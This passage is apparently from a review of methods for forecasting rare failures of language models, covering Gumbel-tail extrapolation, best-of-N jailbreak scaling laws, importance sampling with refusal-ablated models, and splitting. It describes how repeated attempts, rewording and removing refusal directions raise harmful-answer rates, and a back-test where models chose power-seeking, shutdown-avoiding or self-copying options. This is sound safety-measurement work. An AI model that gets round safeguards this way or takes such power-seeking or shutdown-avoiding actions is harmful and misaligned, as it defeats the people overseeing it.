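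Exact sentences rarely have probabilities this high, so Jones and colleagues switched to the probability of the key word given that the model had already produced the words before it. An attacker could exploit this only where the service lets users write the start of the model's answer. Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random evaluation sets per substance, set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and forecast only where fewer than 1/m of the queries exceeded the threshold, so that the evaluation set would usually contain no such query.

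The baseline did far worse on this task than on worst-query risk because a small error in a high quantile becomes a large error in frequency. On the purchasing agent's line, requests with a probability above 0.45 are three times as common as requests above 0.5. A method that estimates 0.45 instead of 0.5 gets the frequency wrong by a factor of three, and the log-normal method made larger errors than that. Its error grew with more data, from 3.3 with 100 queries to 4.0 with 1,000. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts over many evaluation sets halved their error, which suggests that much of it came from which queries happened to be sampled. A developer with only one evaluation set cannot do this averaging.

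They simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries to study aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once. To forecast it, they took elicitation probabilities from the evaluation set for ordinary queries and from the extended line for the rarest ones. Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to cause a failure. In the purchasing example, the most dangerous 1% of requests alone would give about a 40% chance of at least one unlawful payment in 100,000 requests, even though the worst single request would probably fail only about 2% of the time.

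### From exact sentences to useful answers

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured the probability of a useful answer in any wording. For each substance, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or 500 outputs per query if fewer than ten queries had produced any success. They then counted the outputs that contained the key word. They left out substances for which some query in a small trial succeeded at least half the time, because a developer would not need a forecast for those.

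The tails still looked roughly straight for many substances, and the average logarithmic error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. (The absolute error is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix.) The error was low partly because the probabilities were higher, for the reason given above. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that needs no theory, the highest probability in the evaluation set, which had a logarithmic error of 0.47. A developer would want a warning when the highest probability is below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in the deployment set. The Gumbel-tail method forecast a value above 0.5 in 75% of these cases. The log-normal baseline could not run because too many queries had an estimated probability of zero.

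The experiment was also less demanding in scale, because its deployment sets held 1,000 to 10,000 queries. The forecasts therefore extrapolated by at most a factor of 100, and some did not extrapolate at all. Even so, sampling 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries takes a million outputs per substance, and 100 outputs are usually too few to distinguish a query that succeeds once in 1,000 runs from one that never succeeds. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on unpromising queries and using importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast from estimates of each query's risk that take less compute.

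### Back-tests on misaligned choices

The second set of experiments involved no attacker. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a business configures a model, by varying the domain, tone and level of detail. They then gave the same model 107 multiple-choice questions under these prompts. Each question offered one ordinary action and one in which the model would gain power, avoid being switched off, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model chooses between analysing the agency's existing policies and creating new ones that would shape how it governs. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option.

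On individual questions, the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. The gap was narrower (0.14 against 0.18) in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 0.5. For trait measures that combined ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.07 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.06 for the baseline. The log-normal forecasts for individual questions were too low about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in four for the Gumbel-tail forecasts.

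A multiple-choice answer is a weak proxy for an action. Choosing "create new policies" in a two-option quiz is different from creating them, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers may not match its behaviour on open-ended prompts. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be asking it whether it would pay a sanctioned broker, rather than watching it process an invoice.

They also tested the forecasts on a practical decision. A tester with a fixed budget can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and wants to find the single most dangerous query. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to rank options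 even if its absolute value is too rough for a release decision.

### The limits of these tests

In every experiment, one generator produced both the evaluation and the deployment queries from the same instructions, so the tests don't show how well the forecasts hold up when users start asking for different things. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast with live data after release. They also note that past usage would not help against attackers who change their queries in response to the model.

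Most of the back-tests extrapolate across two orders of magnitude, and the longest covers about three. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six, about twice as many as the longest back-test, so the researchers understate the difficulty when they argue that reaching billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot".

All the tested models date from 2024, and the method of computing p that needs the least compute suits them better than it suits many later systems. If a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, the probability of an answer is an average over all the chains it might have written, so a single pass through the model can't compute it. The repeated-sampling experiment is more relevant to these systems, but it is the smaller of the two experiments.

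### Repeated attempts at one request

The forecasts above are for many different queries, each run once, but someone who wants a model to fail can also submit the same request repeatedly. If a request has an elicitation probability of 0.0004, then 1,000 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9996^1000, or about 33%. Researchers usually average this probability over a set of requests to get R(N), the share of requests on which an attacker can expect to succeed within N attempts each.

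The first forecasts of this kind came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, with small random changes to the prompt each time, and found that R(N) followed a power law closely for most models:

−log R(N) = c · N^(−d)

With text prompts, Hughes and colleagues reached success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10,000 attempts. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. At 7,200 attempts, the error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

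This power law is puzzling because, for any single request, the chance of N failures in a row, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially in N, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual requests follow the exponential pattern, both in the data of Hughes and colleagues and on 128 mathematics problems that models attempted repeatedly.

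Their explanation is that requests differ in difficulty. After N attempts, an attacker has probably succeeded on requests with p well above 1/N and failed on most of those with p well below it. The failure rate of the whole set therefore depends on how many requests have a p below roughly 1/N. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^N is 1/(N + 1), a power law with exponent 1, even though each request follows an exponential curve. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the average follows a power law with exponent d if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(d−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

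Meta's openly available model Llama 3 8B had been an exception to the power law, as its success rates rose much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found that all 159 requests succeeded against it within the available attempts, so there was no group of very difficult requests to slow the rise in the average.

The forecast share of requests that eventually succeed therefore depends on the queries with the lowest elicitation probabilities, whereas the Gumbel-tail method forecasts worst-query risk from those with the highest. Testers know least about the lowest probabilities, since a request that fails 100 times out of 100 might have a p of 0.005 or zero.

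### Fitting the spread of difficulty

If the spread of difficulty causes the power law, a forecaster can estimate the spread and calculate the curve from it. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about ten times smaller than that of a straight-line fit to the success curve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why the straight-line fit does badly. The points on the success curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and they vary in precision. The power law may also hold only at large N. The failure rate can fall steeply at first and more slowly later, and a line fitted to the early part will then forecast too many successes.

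They also found that the earlier method of estimating the spread, which sorted requests into bins, gave too much weight to the hardest ones. Their replacement uses the count of successes for each request directly and assumes that the probabilities p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes in n attempts then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, and they estimate α and β by maximum likelihood. With a total budget of 10,000 samples, the new forecasts matched the results of 10,000 samples per request much better than the older methods did. The researchers also recommend spending more attempts on the requests that have succeeded least, since those determine the curve at large N.

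Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the same model into a short formula. Averaging (1 − p)^N over a Beta distribution gives, for large N,

R(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Since the tester has already measured the success rate at n attempts, the constant in front can drop out:

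R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n/N)^α

If half the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1^0.4, or about 80%. Reaching 95% would take about 32,000 attempts. With an α of 0.8 it would take only about 1,800. (Feng and colleagues remark that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, which is the reverse of what their formula implies.)

They tested the second formula on the same 159 requests, with three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges of success. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The average error across the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, had an average error of 12.04 points because it assumes that a request can never succeed if all 100 attempts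 failed. In the hardest case for both methods on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 88.6%, the Beta forecast was 82.5% and the simple forecast was 67.0%.

Nine of the twelve Beta forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact, so the method still tends to underestimate the risk, although by small amounts. The tested range is only a factor of ten in most of the results, and the true rates at 1,000 attempts were all above 72%, which leaves little room for a large error. None of the twelve forecasts tests a success rate that is near zero after 100 attempts, as one would hope for in a well-protected model. In that case, α would have to be estimated from only a few successes.

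Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than trained adversarial suffixes on the first attempt but overtook them by the fifteenth. A company that tested each request only once would have focused its defences on the suffixes, even though random changes worked better for attackers who could retry that many times.

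### Requests that never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so R(N) must approach 100% as N grows. But a filter may block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues add a share π of such requests to the model, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. A hundred attempts cannot reliably distinguish a request with p = 0 from one with p = 0.0001, yet 10,000 attempts on the second would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The forecast at large N therefore depends on π, which the small test cannot measure, and the developer would have to justify its value from knowledge of how the filter works.

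Researchers also disagree about what happens at very large N when no request is completely safe. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a general mixture model in which a minimum success probability, shared by all requests, eventually replaces the power law with an exponential approach to 100%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law, and that the exponential phase is consistent with the finite size of the datasets. A list of 159 requests always has a hardest one, and once N is large compared with 1 divided by its p, the share of attacks that still fail shrinks exponentially. If this explains the exponential phase, a longer list would postpone it.

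These laws all assume that attempts are independent and that p stays constant. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adjust each prompt in response to the last refusal, and the framework in *Escaping Alignment* also leaves them out. An attacker who learns from failure can raise p with every attempt, so a success curve measured with independent attempts gives no upper limit on how fast that attacker will succeed.

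## Measuring very small failure probabilities by biased sampling

Forecasts built on elicitation probabilities need a measurement of p for every tested query. If p is one in 10,000, estimating it to within about 10% by running the query repeatedly takes a million runs. Statisticians have long avoided such large samples by sampling from a distorted version of the system that fails often, then correcting each result for the distortion. In principle, this measures the small probability itself, unlike the Gumbel-tail method.

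### Correcting for the bias

Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives output x to a certain query, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability p is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible outputs. Importance sampling draws outputs from a different distribution Q, the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing, so

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x)

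The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from Q, in which each failure counts with weight P(x)/Q(x). The tester draws k outputs from Q, adds up the weights of the failures, and divides by k. On average this gives exactly p, as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

Suppose that, on one request, the purchasing agent pays a sanctioned broker in one run in 10,000, always with the same payment order. The company makes a careless copy of the agent that writes this order in half of its runs. Each run that writes the order gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 48 of 100 runs end in the payment, the estimate is 48 × 0.0002/100 = 0.000096. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, so 100 runs of the copy give about the same precision as a million runs of the agent.

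The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real agent does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods use proposals that approximate it.

### How a stable estimate can be wrong

Suppose the agent can fail on this request in two ways. In one run in 100,000 it pays the broker by name, and in nine runs in 100,000 it pays a shell company that the broker owns. The total failure rate is still one in 10,000. The careless copy pays the broker by name in half of its runs but the shell company in only one run in 100,000. A payment to the broker by name therefore has a weight of 0.00002, and a payment to the shell company has a weight of 9.

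A test of 1,000 runs of the copy will probably contain about 500 payments to the broker and none to the shell company. The estimate will then be one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 3%. Repeating the test is unlikely to expose the error, since ten tests have a 90% chance of containing no payment to the shell company. In about 1% of tests, a single payment to the shell company raises the estimate to 0.009, which is 90 times too high. These rare overestimates make the average correct, but a company that runs one test will most likely see the low figure. Direct sampling with too few runs at least returns zero, so the tester knows to fall back on the rule of three.

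Biased sampling is also harder for long outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of a text is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of this ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2, and by the usual formula for such weights, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 18 equally weighted ones. Over 1,600 tokens, the standard deviation is 4, and 1,000 samples are equivalent to less than one.

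### Rare inputs to small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, tested estimation methods against known answers. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular token as its next one. The model always outputs the token to which it assigns the highest probability, so all the randomness is in the input. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to establish the true probabilities, and tested the methods on target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

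They compared two families of methods. The first was importance sampling over inputs. One version uses the model's gradients to identify which tokens at each position would raise the target's score, and samples those tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through the space of inputs, biased towards those that give the target a higher score. Both then reweight the sampled inputs by their probability in the original distribution.

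The second family, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary random inputs, without searching for an input that triggers the target. The estimate is the probability that this distribution assigns to activations that would produce the target. The simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. It assumes the two parts are independent, so it can recombine parts from different inputs and get 100 million combinations from 10,000 inputs.

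Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both families did better than direct sampling. But *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that methods based on a model's internals are more promising, using the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Importance sampling can only estimate the probability of a failure if it finds inputs that cause it. Wu and Hilton describe a counterexample based on a hash function, which turns an input into a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. If a model misbehaved only when the first 100 binary digits of the code matched a fixed pattern, no search would find such an input, but someone who understood the mechanism could work out that the probability is about one in 10³⁰.

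### The ranking depends on how errors are scored

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss function that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needs the estimates would not have.

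Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the adjustment and used a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. On the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because its search found no input that triggered them. Quadratic logit decomposition never returned zero, but it overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because its errors were overestimates.

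The new method uses splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on through nine thresholds, the chance of passing all nine is one in a billion. The method scores each activation in a population by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the highest-ranked other token. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, replaces them with copies of the others, and randomly perturbs the copies while keeping their scores above the threshold. It repeats this until the target token ranks first, then multiplies the fractions that survived each round to estimate the probability.

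The random moves follow a fitted distribution of activations, so the estimate again depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In their tuning experiments, settings that used a normal distribution had a median loss about five times higher. The sampler may also reach activations that no real text would produce.

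Errors still varied from token to token, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude depending on the case. The reference values are also uncertain for the least likely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%.

### Rare answers to harmful requests

Unlike in this benchmark, a large chat model can give a harmful answer to the same request on some runs and not on others. Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied this case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without trying to trick the models. They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.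 A second language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

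Each request gets 10,000 chances to produce a harmful answer, so a judge's mistakes could inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even for a perfectly safe model. The judge flagged answers to 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which rules out a uniform error rate above about one in 50,000. Judging errors alone therefore cannot account for the 74% on Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge misreads that model's refusals far more often.

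To estimate each request's probability with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used a less safe version of each model as the proposal. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then partly removed this "refusal direction" while the model was running. The modified model refuses less often, and making it requires no training.

They then brought the proposal closer to the original model in two ways. They could blend the two models' probabilities at every token, which ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can. They could also let the unsafe model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. After the switch, every ratio is 1, so the rest of the text adds no variation to the weight. They chose the strength of the steering, the blend, and the switching point in a trial on 10% of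 the requests, and used one proposal for all requests. A single proposal may fit some requests badly, as in the shell company example.

For most requests, the estimates from 1,000 proposal samples agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities on the order of one in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that probability, 500 direct samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

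The comparison becomes weak at about this level because the 10,000 direct samples contain only one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which the direct samples contained no harmful answer. If a request has a p of one in 100,000, the direct samples have about a 10% chance of containing a harmful answer, and if they do, the reference value is at least ten times too high. Agreement at the low end is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and the experiment doesn't test estimates far below one in 10,000. The reported 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples is the ratio of the 10,000 direct samples to the 1,000 or 500 from the proposal.

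The same method also worked for failures that don't involve a harmful request. Angell and colleagues estimated how often two of the models would flatter a user or invent facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

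### The effect of rewording

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much p depends on the wording of a request. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the 313 requests 25 times each. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four because of biological hazards. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for one rewording. For Phi-4, rewording the same question raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%.

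The lowest of these figures come from the range that nobody checked, where estimates would be too low if the proposal missed some kinds of failure. The exact size of the increases is therefore uncertain, but direct sampling confirmed that rewording had a large effect. On a subset of 100 requests, each sampled 100 times, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their most dangerous wording. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

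Some of the increase may come from rewordings that changed the meaning of the request. Angell and colleagues consider the rewordings generally equivalent to the originals, but a few of their published examples are milder. In one, the original user wants to "trick" a shop into a refund, while the user in the reworded version admits fault and is thinking of disputing a charge. A model could reasonably treat the two requests differently.

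A probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a request that users will phrase in many ways. Rewording can also change p, which the laws for repeated attempts assume is constant. Someone who repeated the original question about xenophobic attitudes would need millions of attempts, whereas someone who tried 25 wordings could need a few dozen.

### A forecast for unseen wordings

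Angell and colleagues then forecast the risk from queries they had not tested. They pooled the 7,725 rewordings and split them at random into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a p above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For instance, if one query in 2,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is about 39%. The forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set at different thresholds.

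The test was easier than forecasting for real deployment, because the random split put rewordings of the same 309 requests on both sides and almost none of the "unseen" queries raised a new subject. The formula also uses the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it gives no chance of a p higher than the highest in the evaluation set. To forecast a billion queries from a few thousand, a developer would still need an extrapolation such as the Gumbel-tail method, with the sampled probabilities as its input. Angell and colleagues suggest this combination, in which the sampled probabilities would replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly used to represent a harmful answer.

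### Sampling without an unsafe model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to the text itself and needs no proposal. The method starts many answers at once with the original model and gives each an equal weight. At intervals it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become failures. It copies answers in the sparsely filled groups, drops some in the crowded ones, and divides each group's total weight equally among its remaining answers.

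Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, so together they carry a weight of 0.01. The method might copy them until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002, and thin out the other 990 to 500. If 50 of the 500 dangerous answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002, or one in 1,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, although bad grouping makes it less precise.

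A harm score for unfinished text is a poor guide early on because the first few words give little evidence of how the answer will turn out. Liu and colleagues therefore grouped early text by the model's activations and switched to the harm score later. Their rarest published comparison used a small model trained on children's stories, which continued one opening sentence into a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the two best versions were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by harm score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

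In the same comparison, the importance sampler of Angell and colleagues had an average relative error of 35%, compared with 1% for one version of the weighted ensemble. The experiment was less precise than these figures suggest. They are errors of an average over many runs, and the reference value has a standard error of about 28% because it came from about a million direct samples that contained only about 13 toxic stories. Single runs of the best version had a standard deviation larger than the probability they were estimating.

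Applying the formula that Liu and colleagues use for their own method to the spread of the published estimates, the importance sampler was only about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling here, compared with a saving of 10 to 20 times on harmful requests. The proposal may have suited the story model and its toxic endings badly, and Liu and colleagues had less reason to tune a rival method than their own. A further test on Llama-3.1-8B also favoured the weighted ensemble, but the reference probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can measure without much difficulty.

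The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues reused samples from a test of one toxicity threshold to estimate how often stories crossed a lower one. Lowering the threshold raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. The weighted ensemble's best estimate was within about 1% of the new rate, while the importance sampler's was 58% too low because its proposal had concentrated on stories that counted as toxic under the old definition. The purchasing company would face the same problem if a government added firms to its sanctions list, because a careless copy built to pay the old firms would seldom pay the new ones.

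Dorman and colleagues (2026) use a different technique to avoid building an unsafe model. According to Angell and colleagues, Dorman's team uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one sample to the next in small random steps, to draw texts from a version of the model's distribution tilted towards outputs that a judge scores highly. The experiments show that the technique can reach unusual outputs, but they measure the readability of children's stories and do not test a safety failure. Parulekar and Liu point out that the technique requires generating whole texts repeatedly.

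### Extrapolating along a path between two models

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, Pernice and Aranguri combine biased sampling with extrapolation. They mix a model's logits with those of a less safe version of the same model. Logits are the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The weight on the original model is λ, so λ = 0 gives the less safe version and λ = 1 gives the original. They found that the logarithm of the rate at which the mixture complied with a harmful request was roughly linear in λ wherever the rate was below 50%. If 10% of runs comply at λ = 0.6 and 1% at λ = 0.7, extending the line to λ = 1 gives a rate of one in 100,000.

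They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model never complied with in 100 runs. They split these into requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 runs and requests it still never complied with, then checked whether the predicted rates ranked the first group above the second. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling.

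This tests ranking, so the predicted rates could all be ten times too high without affecting the result. The fitting procedure may well push them upwards. It stops at the first value of λ with no compliant run, so a low rate enters the fit only if at least one run happened to comply, which tends to make the line too flat. The importance sampler in this comparison was also weaker than that of Angell and colleagues, because it sampled from the fully unsafe model instead of a proposal tuned to be close to the original.

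A reader's comment on the post describes a case in which the line would give too low an estimate. Suppose the original model calls a user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the unsafe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Mixing in more of the unsafe version makes only "numbskull" more common, so the line gives an estimate of one insult in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. The commenter proposes limiting how much the mixture can raise the probability of any token. If it could at most double the probability of each of ten tokens and left the others unchanged, no outcome could become more than 1,024 times as likely. If the mixture then failed in half of its runs, the original model would have to fail in at least about one run in 2,000. This would give a lower bound on p but no upper bound.

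### What each method needs and how far it has been checked

| Work | What the tester needs | Gain over direct sampling | Smallest probability checked against direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Model weights and an exactly specified input distribution | More accurate estimates | About one in a billion, for single tokens |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations in the final layer | No factor reported | About one in a billion, for single tokens |
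| Angell and colleagues | Model weights, to build the unsafe version | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | About one in 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations and a score for unfinished text | About 2 times at the rarest published setting | About one in 80,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Logits of the model and of a less safe version | Up to 30 times fewer runs, for ranking requests | One in 100,000, as a yes-or-no outcome |

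The smallest probabilities have been measured on the least realistic tasks, which use models of one to four layers and a single output token. For whole answers from chat models, direct checks have only reached rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. At a million tasks a day, the purchasing company would care about rates of one in a million or lower, but no one has yet checked rates that low on a realistic system. A company that rents its model from another firm usually could not use these methods, because it has no access to the weights or activations.

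### Shared limits

All the methods for full answers depend on an automatic judge, and they measure how often the judge flags an answer. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, the measured rate will be about 11 in a million, and taking more samples will not correct it. Errors in the judge's scores can also distort a tail fitted to them. The measured rate can also be too low, because a capable system might cause harm in a way that the judge does not recognise.

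Most of the evidence concerns short answers to single requests. Angell and colleagues give formulas for models that reason before they answer and for conversations with several turns, but they tested neither. For conversations, the weight becomes a product over all the model's turns, and a simulated user has to supply the replies. If the ratios keep varying, estimates for an agent that writes thousands of tokens between reading an invoice and paying it will suffer the loss of effective samples described above. Restricting the unsafe model to a few early tokens would reduce the variation, but it would help only with failures that those tokens can trigger.

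A precise p for every tested request also provides no information about untested requests. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions partly because ordinary prompts failed too rarely for them to check the estimates. They recommend modeling ordinary users as a next step.

Biased sampling works by making failures happen, and some failures may be too dangerous to provoke. If the careless purchasing copy were connected to a real bank, 500 runs would produce about 250 unlawful payments. The company could connect it to a simulated bank instead, but an agent may behave differently in a simulation, and some failures depend on how real people and systems respond. The unsafe copy could also cause harm if someone stole it or connected it to real accounts by mistake.

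The objection is weaker for harmful text because the answers can stay inside the laboratory, and Pernice and Aranguri note that developers usually already have less safe versions of their models. For agents, a tester could use splitting to estimate the chance that the agent drafts an unlawful payment, and stop each run at the draft. This would estimate the rate of a near miss, so the company would still need to know how often such a draft gets past its checks.

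## Controlled tests in which tail forecasts went wrong

A back-test measures how far a forecast missed but does not explain the miss. Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the errors of the Gumbel-tail method come from, and then built tasks on which it fails. They compare the forecast of the highest score in a deployment set with the highest score observed there, and split the difference into three terms:

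forecast − observed maximum ≈ noise + curvature − missing failure mode

There is also a remainder, which is small when the tail is smooth and the evaluation set is large. Noise usually makes the forecast too high, curvature can make it too high or too low, and a missing failure mode can only make it too low.

### Noise and curvature

Noise causes forecast errors even when the tail is perfectly straight, meaning that the score rises by a fixed amount each time tasks become e times (about 2.7 times) rarer. The ten highest evaluation scores scatter around the true line, and this scatter makes the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts too high on average. Besides the rank convention, one cause is that the method fits the logarithm of rarity to the score and then solves for the score. The resulting line rises faster than one made by fitting the score to the logarithm of rarity.

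When the deployment set is 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the forecast is too high by about 1.5 steps on average, which matches the worst score to expect among 4.6 times as many tasks as the developer planned for. This average error is mild and in the safe direction, but individual forecasts vary much more. With 44 evaluation tasks and 891 deployment tasks, the average error is +1.0 step and the standard deviation is about 3 steps, equivalent to a 20-fold change in the number of tasks. A developer with one evaluation set can therefore get a forecast well below the truth even when every assumption of the method holds.

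Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias exactly, but applying them also gives up a margin on the safe side. The scatter is harder to remove, since at these sizes no forecast that shifts and rescales with the ten highest scores can reduce the mean squared error on a straight tail by more than about half.

Curvature causes errors because the forecast extends the tail as a straight line. If the tail thins out faster and faster, as a normal distribution's does, the true maximum falls below that line and the forecast is too high. If it thins out more and more slowly, the forecast is too low, as it was for the rain in Venezuela.

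Fitting the line to more scores reduces the scatter but can reverse the direction of the error. For a tenfold extrapolation, the average noise error changes from positive to negative at about 80 scores. For the length of chatbot replies, the forecast was 1.5 steps too low when the line was fitted to the 500 highest scores. For the average improbability of the tokens in a reply, going from 10 scores to 500 raised the error from +1.1 steps to +6.7. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this increase to the curved part of the tail, which the wider fit includes.

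### A failure mode that the evaluation set missed

The password game shows how a forecast can go wrong when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of task. A system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B, a small openly available model, a one-word password and tells it never to reveal the password. A user prompt then tries to extract the password. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model's next token is the password.

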